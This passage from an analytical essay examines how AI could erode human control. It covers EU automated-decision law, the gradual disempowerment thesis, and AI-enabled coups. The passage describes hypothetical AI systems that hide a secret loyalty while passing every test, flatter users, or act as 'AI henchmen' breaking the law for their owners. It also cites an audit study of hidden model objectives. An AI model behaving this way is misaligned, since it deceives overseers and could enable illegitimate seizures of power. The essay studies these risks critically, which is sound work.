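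He would allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable system that answers questions but can't act on its own. He would also allow a general assistant of limited ability. But he thinks people should keep the important decisions, and any autonomous part should come with a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure. A benefits agent is narrow enough that his strictest rules wouldn't apply, but refusing someone's only income looks like an important decision. The 97 percent accuracy target that Ilves and colleagues suggest would count as a guarantee only if the benefits office could show why it expected to meet the target.

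Aguirre's proposal is closer to a halt on AGI than to a permanent ban. He would let humanity choose to build it later, with much better scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law restricts automated decisions according to their effect on people, however simple the software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. EU or national law can also authorise automated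 decisions with suitable safeguards, and a public benefits office would usually have to rely on this exception.

Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. A company might escape the rule by having an employee pass on the machine's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

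The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the judges relied on a German court's description, in which lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. They also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender counted as making a decision, borrowers could not use their rights over automated decisions against SCHUFA, the organisation that knew how the score worked.

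Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the credit-scoring agency now has to comply with Article 22 too. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ruling did not end credit scoring, because the CJEU left a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted it.

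A credit score would rank lowest on Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the program only produces a number. Yet that number determined whether people got loans. The same reasoning might also apply to the Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s, who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposals. Courts have not yet decided how far the ruling extends beyond credit, but it gives them a way to examine what officials actually do with a recommendation.

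The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the first compromise draft that member states discussed dropped the change. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the position that member states agreed on 21 October 2026, does not mention the change. Member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once Parliament has its own position.

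### Articles 5 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds bans and design requirements. Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and using someone's profile or personality as the sole basis for predicting that they will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. Two later bans, which have little to do with who makes decisions, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

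Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants, borrowers or people claiming essential public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems, neither article requires a person to decide each case.

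The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, which had been due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, credit, policing and public benefits |
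| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

A benefits office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, if the design doesn't change significantly. A bank that starts using a lending system the same month might never have to comply, as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to keep old systems. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover Trelleborg's benefits software, although Article 22 could still apply.

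### Would people decide any better?

Critics of restriction point out that officials can be biased, slow and hard to question. The Dutch grants office treated students unequally before it had any computers. Mitchell and colleagues accept that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, but reply that the language models in many AI agents are inconsistent too, and that treating everyone alike can disadvantage people who need more help.

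Defenders of human decision-making can avoid much of the delay by requiring a person only for refusals. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims a year and software can safely grant 85,000 of them. If officials spend half an hour on each of the other 15,000, the work takes 7,500 hours, or about five full-time caseworkers at 1,500 hours a year. Examining every claim would take about 33 caseworkers. Requiring a person for refusals does less to reduce bias, because people still make all the refusals. The office would have to record their reasons and compare how different caseworkers treat similar claims.

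Requiring a human decision can also lead to officials simply signing what the machine proposes. An official who has to approve 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and experiments on human review give reason to doubt that people catch most of a machine's errors even when they have more time. Defenders of the requirement answer that an office working this way is evading it, and that the SCHUFA ruling lets courts treat the machine's output as the real decision. A stricter law could limit the number of cases per official, or have officials decide some cases before they see the machine's answer. These measures would use up much of the money that automation saves, so there is good reason to reserve them for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

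The remaining objection is that restrictions bind law-abiding people first. A careful ministry might wait for a safety test while criminals use agents to file thousands of false claims. Aguirre accepts that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving abroad, so he proposes controlling the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips, so governments could enforce a cap through a handful of firms. The chips could also be designed to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission.

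This would probably work for a while. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the largest models followed the same trend, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain and defends them partly as a way to gain time.

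Evasion is a much smaller problem for rules about public offices, because a Swedish town, for example, can't move abroad to avoid Article 22. The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), although Aguirre considers enforcement against American firms weak. To catch criminals, a ministry that requires a person to decide every refusal can still use software to find suspicious claims, as long as an official then investigates them.

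## The case that control fades even when every system works

Requiring a person to decide every refusal protects claimants from some of the software's mistakes, but it does much less to stop a government from gradually ceasing to need the people it serves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them in many small steps, even if no machine rebels and nobody seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

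### How people would lose influence

People influence institutions partly through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. A party that cuts pensions may lose the next election, and a baker who sells bad bread loses customers. The rest of their influence comes from implicit alignment, where an institution has reason to treat people well because it needs them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whether or not anyone votes on it, and a government that needs soldiers has a reason not to make young people hate it.

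Replacing people with machines weakens implicit alignment directly. Kungsbacka's social workers could leave in protest, but a town that used software for all their work would have no staff who could do so. The effect on explicit control is less direct. People who earn less spend less, so companies have less reason to care what they want. People keep their votes, but if ministers rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones, voters will find it harder to tell what the government is doing and who decided it.

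Competition can drive all this even if no one wants the result. Suppose two firms each spend €10,000 a month on work. One pays a person €5,000 and spends the rest on software that does the work of five people, so it gets the work of six. The other spends everything on the same software and gets the work of ten. Investors will prefer the second firm, and the first will probably have to copy it or close.

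Culture has also depended on people's work. A belief that stopped people from farming or raising children would tend to die out with the communities that held it. Once machines do the farming, a community can hold such a belief and stay rich. Machines would also produce more of what people read and watch. A news site that earns its money from clicks already has a reason to publish upsetting headlines, and better software would do exactly what the site's owner wanted by finding more upsetting ones.

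Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of control in each area to cause losses in the others. Firms that profit from automation can pay for campaigns and media that present it as progress. Voters who accept this will elect governments that make automation easier, and the firms will then have more to spend. The researchers argue that at some point people could no longer reverse the process.

### A state that lives on profits

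In a hypothetical country, tax revenue moves from wages to the profits of automated firms, and incentives change as a result. The firms that pay half of all profit tax could move abroad.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | €80 billion | €20 billion |
| Tax on profits | €20 billion | €100 billion |
| Total revenue | €100 billion | €120 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of wage income disappears | 8 percent | 1.7 percent |
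| Loss if the mobile firms leave | 10 percent | 42 percent |

The government is richer than before and could easily pay everyone more, but it now has much more to fear from a few firms than from a strike. It also has less to gain by investing in people. At a tax rate of 40 percent, a training scheme that costs €1 billion and raises wages by €3 billion brings in €1.2 billion in tax. If machines do most of the work, the same scheme might raise wages by only €500 million and bring in €200 million.

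The benefits office's software could pay every claimant the right amount on time, and its appeals process could correct any errors, while parliament found it a little easier each year to lower the amount. Claimants could still vote against the cuts. The argument depends on how much their votes achieve once the government needs nothing else from them.

### What oil states suggest

Several countries depend largely on oil, which earns their governments money without much work from most citizens. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. No country yet depends on the profits of automated firms, so rentier states are the nearest historical test of whether governments serve people less when they don't need to tax them.

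In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say. Oil money also pays for security forces that can put down opposition. Finally, growth from oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy. The first two explanations are close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from automation.

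In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) doubted that comparing countries with one another could show whether dependence on oil makes them less democratic. A country can depend heavily on oil because it has little other industry. Oil income of $10 billion is half of a $20 billion economy but only 2 percent of a $500 billion one. Whatever kept the smaller economy from developing other industries, such as a long history of weak government, may also have kept the country from becoming democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to track how each country changed as its resource income rose or fell. They found no systematic tendency for resource income to make countries less democratic.

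Andersen and Ross reexamined this analysis and found that once governments in developing countries took control of their oil industries in the 1970s, oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. A study that covers two centuries can miss this effect, because governments received little of the oil money for most of that time.

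Even the later pattern has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by the political scientist Thad Dunning on Latin America and reports that countries there with oil were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there with oil were more likely to democratise. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* argues that money from sources other than taxes helps stabilise democracies as well as dictatorships. This fits with Ross's later review, *Politics of the Resource Curse*, which finds that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last longer.

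Norway had been a democracy for decades when companies found a major oil field in its part of the North Sea in 1969. It has remained one, and it puts its oil revenue into a public fund, of which it spends only a small part each year. So a state can receive a lot of money from sources other than ordinary taxes and still serve its people well, at least if they already had firm control of it. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run its hospitals, schools and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people.

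### How far the comparison carries

In one way, the danger is probably greater than the example of oil states suggests. Even a very rich oil state needs soldiers, officials and engineers, whether local or foreign, who can refuse orders or leave. Automation could remove much of this dependence on people, as well as the dependence on taxes.

The comparison may mislead in other ways. A government can take control of an oil field fairly easily because the field can't move, but an automated firm may be able to move, and the state may end up depending on the firm's owners. In the 1970s, the effects of oil depended on who received the money, which suggests that the taxation and ownership of automated firms will matter a great deal. Oil states also sell to countries where most people still work. If automation spread everywhere, there would be no such countries, and that situation has no historical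 precedent.

The evidence supports a narrower premise than Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs. Governments that already ignore their people can do so for longer if they don't depend on them for taxes. It is much less clear that established democracies stop serving their citizens when revenue comes from elsewhere. Norway has had oil for half a century and shows little sign of such a decline so far, though a gradual one could take longer.

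### Would a loyal adviser be enough?

Many critics think people would notice that they were losing control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay he describes as rough notes, Davidson (2025) assumes that AI systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably try to do what the people they work for want. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could then ask a truthful and very capable AI adviser whether they were about to lose power. If so, they would have every reason to stop. Only a few dozen people would have to agree, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation. Davidson also thinks that AI systems representing each citizen's political interests could solve many of the problems of overseeing the state.

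Jan Kulveit answers that states and corporations would have such systems too. As an illustration, he supposes that people now hold 60 percent of the world's agency, meaning roughly the ability to pursue goals, and that corporations and states hold 20 percent each. If everyone gets a personal AI, there would have to be a reason for corporations and states to get none. If they get their own, theirs will probably be better, because they can pay for more computing power.

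Suppose people have 60 units of agency, and corporations and states have 20 each. If personal AIs double what people can do, while the systems that corporations and states buy multiply their abilities by six, all three end up with 120 units. People can do twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to a third.

Rich organisations already have better lawyers than most people, but those lawyers are human, and an opponent can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit thinks that a cheap personal model would have little chance against the best model a large company could afford. A company's AIs could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal AIs would serve users with different aims. This is also a problem for Krier's bargaining scheme. Kulveit still thinks that personal AIs would help somewhat, but he doesn't think they can replace a state designed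 to protect its citizens' influence.

Critics reply that corporations and states don't hold power separately from people. Shareholders own companies, ministers run departments, and both would have advisers too. Board members would presumably vote against a new way of running the company if they learned it would leave them powerless. If the critics are right, a few people will probably gain power over everyone else, which is the subject of the next section.

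Kulveit doubts that the people formally in charge of large organisations really control them. He points out that HM Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the British king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. The example is awkward because English kings seem to have lost their power through open struggle rather than gradually and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed.

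A better argument concerns whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the president personally, it could make the president a dictator, and courts, officials and voters would try to prevent that. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving decisions they had no real part in. Davidson asks why such a system wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. It might, but "protect the public" leaves much to interpretation, as the Dutch grants office found even with travel expenses.

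Even with good advice, leaders may choose badly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it liked afterwards. Rivals who refused such deals could fall behind and have to accept them too. Leaders might agree that they should cooperate but not on how to divide the gains. Political leaders already appoint poor advisers when better ones are available.

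How serious this is depends largely on how much relative strength a group loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose two groups compete for resources, and only one requires its AI to leave people in control. If that group loses 2 percent of its relative strength once as a result, it can easily survive. If it loses 2 percent every year, it has about 36 percent of its original relative strength after 50 years. Neither critics nor defenders of the thesis have measured the loss. Critics expect it to happen only once, because a loyal AI could gather resources just as aggressively as a disloyal one and then let people decide how to use them. Defenders expect it to continue, because checking that each new system is loyal takes time, and careless groups will skip the checks.

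### Ownership, culture and time to respond

Davidson also objects that people needn't lose economic power when they lose their wages. People own the companies and the machines, so the profits would go to them, and AI systems could invest the money on their behalf. If AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. He accepts that this would leave a small fraction of people owning most of the wealth, but denies that it would leave everyone powerless.

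This is a strong objection to the claim that people would lose all power, but it does little for a person with no shares. Property is also less secure than it looks when it is all someone has. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas someone who lives on investments depends entirely on the state to protect those investments. Kulveit adds that income may be in people's names without their having much say in how it is used.

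On culture, Davidson argues that people would still choose what to watch and read, that those who chose badly would do visibly worse, and that others would copy the people who were doing well. But culture also shapes what people want, so a company that produces most of it can influence their choices as well as respond to them. Davidson replies that people would own the AIs that produced the culture. Even if they did, the owner of a business that makes its money from clicks may not share the audience's interests.

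Davidson is more persuasive about time. A sudden takeover could leave no chance to respond, but people can study a gradual change as it happens and use AI to help them respond. Handing a decision to an AI also isn't necessarily a loss if the AI decides better and people can take the decision back. Davidson's rough guess is that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But his own attempt to defend the thesis convinced him more than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AIs that flatter their users and play down distant dangers. Many users prefer these systems to truthful ones, and those who use AI most freely grow richer and adopt beliefs that justify doing so.

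Part of the disagreement is over the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for a system that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. The click-seeking news software would meet this definition. It would fail a stricter one that required a system to serve everyone it affected, and so would most of the systems in these scenarios. Under the stricter definition, the thesis is hard to separate from the ordinary worry about misaligned AI. The thesis is still useful because a company can sell a system that meets Kulveit's definition and truthfully say it works.

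### Why wouldn't people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have gone on strike partly to win rules on AI. Many people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the machine-breakers did.

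Jedlička also thinks that countries will develop differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly than either. A worldwide and permanent loss of control would have to happen under all these systems. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", perhaps before the technology arrives.

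Jedlička is right that the scenario lacks an account of resistance. But resistance often works because an institution needs the people who resist. A strike by screenwriters does little harm to a studio that can make films without them. Resistance likewise does little harm to a government that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that automated security forces could hold off a revolt. Jedlička's mechanism is therefore strongest early on, while people still have something to withhold. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

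### Which steps hold up

The argument's first step, that institutions depend on people less if machines replace people's work, is sound. Nobody knows how far that replacement will go, but this is a question about the technology. The second step is that institutions will then serve people less. There is moderate evidence for this from oil-rich dictatorships and weak evidence from democracies. It seems likely to hold for people who already have little formal power, such as claimants who can't easily vote or appeal.

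The claim that losses in different areas reinforce one another is plausible but largely untested. Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state, which now serve people tolerably well, wouldn't keep each other that way. For example, a well-educated electorate can tax automated firms and spend the money on schools. Kulveit and colleagues show that losses in one area could lead to losses in others, but not that they usually would.

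The case is weakest on whether disempowerment would be complete and permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of people's influence, and the loss of any realistic way to restore it. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone isn't disempowerment as long as people can revise the arrangement or replace the system. There is good evidence of delegation, and the Dutch grants office shows that a single institution can find it very hard to reverse, but this is far from showing that a whole civilisation would be unable to reverse it.

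A serious argument remains that most people could lose influence without any system failing. It gives much less reason to believe that the owners and rulers would lose theirs, unless they have to keep giving something up to stay in charge. The problem could get worse if people become less able to check machines' decisions or lose the skills they would need to take over again.

### What would count as evidence

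A good test of the thesis would follow countries as the share of government revenue that comes from wages falls. If spending on people without property then fell relative to what the state could afford, and their legal rights weakened, that would support the thesis. If rights and services held up over several decades, that would count heavily against it. Researchers would have to compare each country with its own past, as Haber and Menaldo did, because countries that automate early may differ in many other ways. More use of AI, or fewer officials, would be weak evidence on its own.

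Strikes and attempts to reverse automation offer quicker evidence. Unions in heavily automated industries may find that their strikes win less than they used to, even with equally strong public support. A parliament may vote to bring back caseworkers and find that no one will pay what it costs. If such reversals turn out to be routine and affordable, the claim that the process is irreversible looks much weaker.

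The dispute over personal AIs is the easiest to test directly. Researchers could have weaker AIs negotiate for residents against stronger ones that represent a company, and see whether the residents keep their share when the residents' AIs can cooperate. Kulveit's research group began experiments on bargaining between AIs but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money.

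## The case that everything depends on who owns and commands the systems

Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect owners and rulers with loyal AI advisers to keep their power even if everyone else loses theirs. People who think ownership and command matter most build on this expectation. They consider an automated institution that perfectly obeys a few people more dangerous than one that works badly, because nobody inside it can obstruct those few people.

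Suppose a minister wants to punish the districts that voted against her, so she tells the benefits office to recheck every claim from them until the claimants give up. In an office with 200 caseworkers, dozens would have to know about the order. Some would probably refuse, and one might call a journalist. An agent with a mandate could start the same afternoon without anyone else knowing. The same agent could pay everyone on time under another minister.

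### Refusal as a check on power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Human officials can also resign in protest, which a software minister, such as the one Albania appointed in 2025, can't do. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and left office, and so did his deputy. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned within a year.

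Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, and the model also has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is still about 90 percent, because the copies will tend to decide the same way. Real officials influence one another, and soldiers often go along with a coup because they think it has already succeeded. So 12 percent is probably too low, but the copies would still be a much weaker check than the officials.

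Officials also refuse orders they ought to follow. In 2015, a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court ruled that they could marry. An obedient machine would have issued the licences. Losing officials' ability to refuse is therefore a gain when the order is lawful and fair, but a danger when it isn't.

### How a small group could seize power

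Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They describe four ways to seize power with military AI and a fifth that doesn't require it.

| Route | How it would work | A proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military robots obey the head of state even when the orders are illegal | No single person can direct enough robots to stage a coup |
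| Secret loyalty | Robots pass every test but serve someone outside the chain of command | Auditors examine the models, and the military uses several suppliers |
| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking tools takes over robots already in service | Defenders use the best tools first to secure critical systems |
| Secret build-up | Machines design and make weapons without human workers who could report it | Several government bodies oversee weapons development |
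| Conventional coup or slow removal of checks | A leader uses AI for propaganda and surveillance, and replaces officials with loyal systems | Rules forbid partisan use of government AI, and many people have access to strategic advice |

A coup wouldn't require robots to replace the whole army. In 1967, 60 soldiers were able to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, because the rest of the army didn't stop them.

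In a crisis, a military may rush and unknowingly buy robots that would take part in a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, who has a legitimate claim to command them, without clear instructions on which comes first.

Secret loyalty could spread from one AI system to another. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do a company's research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and a military might eventually buy one of these systems. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. Whether an audit finds a secret loyalty may therefore depend on how much access the company gives the auditors.

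The fifth route matters most for ordinary public offices and requires the least new technology. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could prosecute opponents for every minor offence and leave supporters alone. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission with AI would be especially dangerous, since the commission's job is to check the leader.

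This argument rests on plausible steps, and nobody has observed a coup of this kind. More than 200 conventional coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experienced them. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but argue that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard could prevent some attempts. That is reasonable, though such safeguards offer little protection against a determined president.

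Using several suppliers also adds little protection if each model is likely to obey. If three independently built models share the 20 officials' work, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all three obey is 73 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it falls to 0.1 percent. The protection therefore depends largely on whether developers can build models that refuse.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

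In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to build law-following agents, which are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its boss and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

The law would impose duties on these agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can now read statutes and court rulings well enough that programmers don't need to translate a few legal rules into code, as many earlier scholars imagined. They care most about the core of constitutional and criminal law and the basic rules on compensation for harm. Before a government could use an agent in a sensitive role, someone would have to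 demonstrate that the agent follows the law.

They explain why later punishment isn't enough with a hypothetical American prison. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The relevant statute covers only "persons", the state may be immune, and the medical staff didn't know the note was false. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that few of the attending scholars disputed that the threat of liability deters government AI agents less than human officials.

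Building such an agent is an unsolved problem. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current training methods often fail, and a model with a secret loyalty could follow the law in every test.

### Who would decide what is lawful

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a strange conclusion and apply it in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have agents predict what a court would decide. The agents would have to ignore the possibility that someone bribes the judge or that the president grants a pardon.

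But many rules that bind governments never come before a court, so the agent would have little basis for a prediction. In the United States, the president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If agents must accept these interpretations, the president can decide what the agents will refuse to do for him. If agents may reject them, software can overrule an elected president on a point of law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

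Courts could also gain too much power, since one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

Someone must also choose whether agents follow a law's wording or its purpose, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings, and how strictly they apply it. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. If a benefits law requires claimants to report new income within seven days, a caseworker may overlook a report that arrives on the eighth. An agent that always enforced the deadline would make the same law much harsher.

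### When the law itself is captured

A government that controls parliament can change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Before the Act, a law-following agent could have refused to carry out decrees that the cabinet had no authority to issue. Afterwards, it might have had to treat them as law. It would have had grounds to object, because the government had arrested opposition members before the vote. But to refuse on those grounds, it would have had to decide for itself that an act of parliament was invalid, and few people would want software to have that authority.

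Developers could train agents to put the constitution above ordinary laws. This would help against a government with a narrow majority, but much less against one that can amend the constitution or choose the judges. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI systems could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This works only if the army still has enough human soldiers. An agent that administers benefits can't stay out of a crisis, because claimants need their money, but it could keep paying them under the old rules.

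People also refuse to do things the law clearly demands. From 1850, US federal law required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and many northerners refused. A law-following agent would probably have obeyed. Developers could train agents to refuse on moral grounds too, but a few companies would then decide which laws their agents obeyed. O'Keefe and colleagues put the law first largely because elected representatives make it, whereas the public has no say in a company's values. In a working democracy, law-following agents would restore an important part of the check that officials provide. They would do much less for people whose rulers have already taken over parliament and the courts.

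### Who gets the gains

Those who command the machines may also keep most of the money the machines make. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes most people richer only if they have enough power to demand a share from those who control it. In medieval Europe, better mills and farming methods mainly enriched landlords and the Church. In Britain, the early textile factories made their owners rich, while workers' wages rose little for decades. Living standards improved more broadly later in the nineteenth century, as workers formed unions and more of them gained the vote.

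Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that the kind of technology matters. A machine that creates new tasks for people tends to raise their wages, and one that only replaces them doesn't. Railways and new industries were also creating jobs, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from unions and votes. The history is also a poor guide to AI if strikes become ineffective, because workers would then need another way to put pressure on owners.

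Public ownership is the most direct candidate. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, and published its training data and methods. Anyone can inspect it or run a copy, and people can still use other models. A national monopoly would be very different. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single, centralised AI project would make coups easier. There might be nobody outside the project who understood its systems well enough to audit them, and there would be no equally capable rival systems to monitor them. The government and the military would depend on one supplier.

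Centralisation could also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. Davidson and colleagues would still avoid it unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. They would want legislators and courts to oversee any centralised government project, and would want several organisations to sell access to its models.

A public fund that pays dividends would leave companies in private hands. Suppose a country of 50 million people has a fund that owns 10 percent of the country's AI companies, which distribute €500 billion a year in profits. Each person would get €1,000 a year. The fund would have 10 percent of the votes at most, and a founder with 51 percent of them could ignore it. Giving each resident one of the fund's votes might not help for long if people could sell them, since votes in organisations run by code often end up with a few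 large holders.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he had the power to. Residents could vote against him, but receiving the dividend had not given them that power.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and others, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a substantial share of the world economy. The promise costs little now because such profits are unlikely. If a clause covered half of all profits above 1 percent of world output, and world output were $120 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion would give away half of the $800 billion above the threshold. That is $400 billion, or $50 for each of 8 billion people. The company would keep the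 other $1.6 trillion and all its authority over the systems.

Effective control consists of four powers, and the proposals differ greatly in how many of them they give the public.

| Proposal | Set the purpose | See what the system does | Contest its decisions | Stop or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following agents | Only by changing the law | No | Partly, since agents would follow court rulings | No, though agents refuse illegal orders |
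| Public ownership | Yes, if elected bodies direct the owner | Only if the owner has to publish it | Only with a separate right of appeal | Yes, if there is an alternative |
| Dividends from a public fund | Slightly, if the fund votes as a shareholder | Little more than other shareholders | No | No |
| Windfall Clause | No | No | No | No |

Money can still help people get some control. Someone with an extra €1,000 can pay for legal advice or stay on strike longer. But a government that can stop the payments could also use them to buy support, as some oil states do.

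### Giving everyone capable agents

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) expect agents to strain democracy in several ways. Agents could feed populist anger by replacing office workers, give a handful of firms great leverage over the state, and flood public debate until real people abandoned it. They could also give would-be autocrats better surveillance and more help with "autocratic legalism", the use of legal methods to dismantle democracy. A leader could "wear the state like an exoskeleton" if its bureaucracy were made up of obedient AI.

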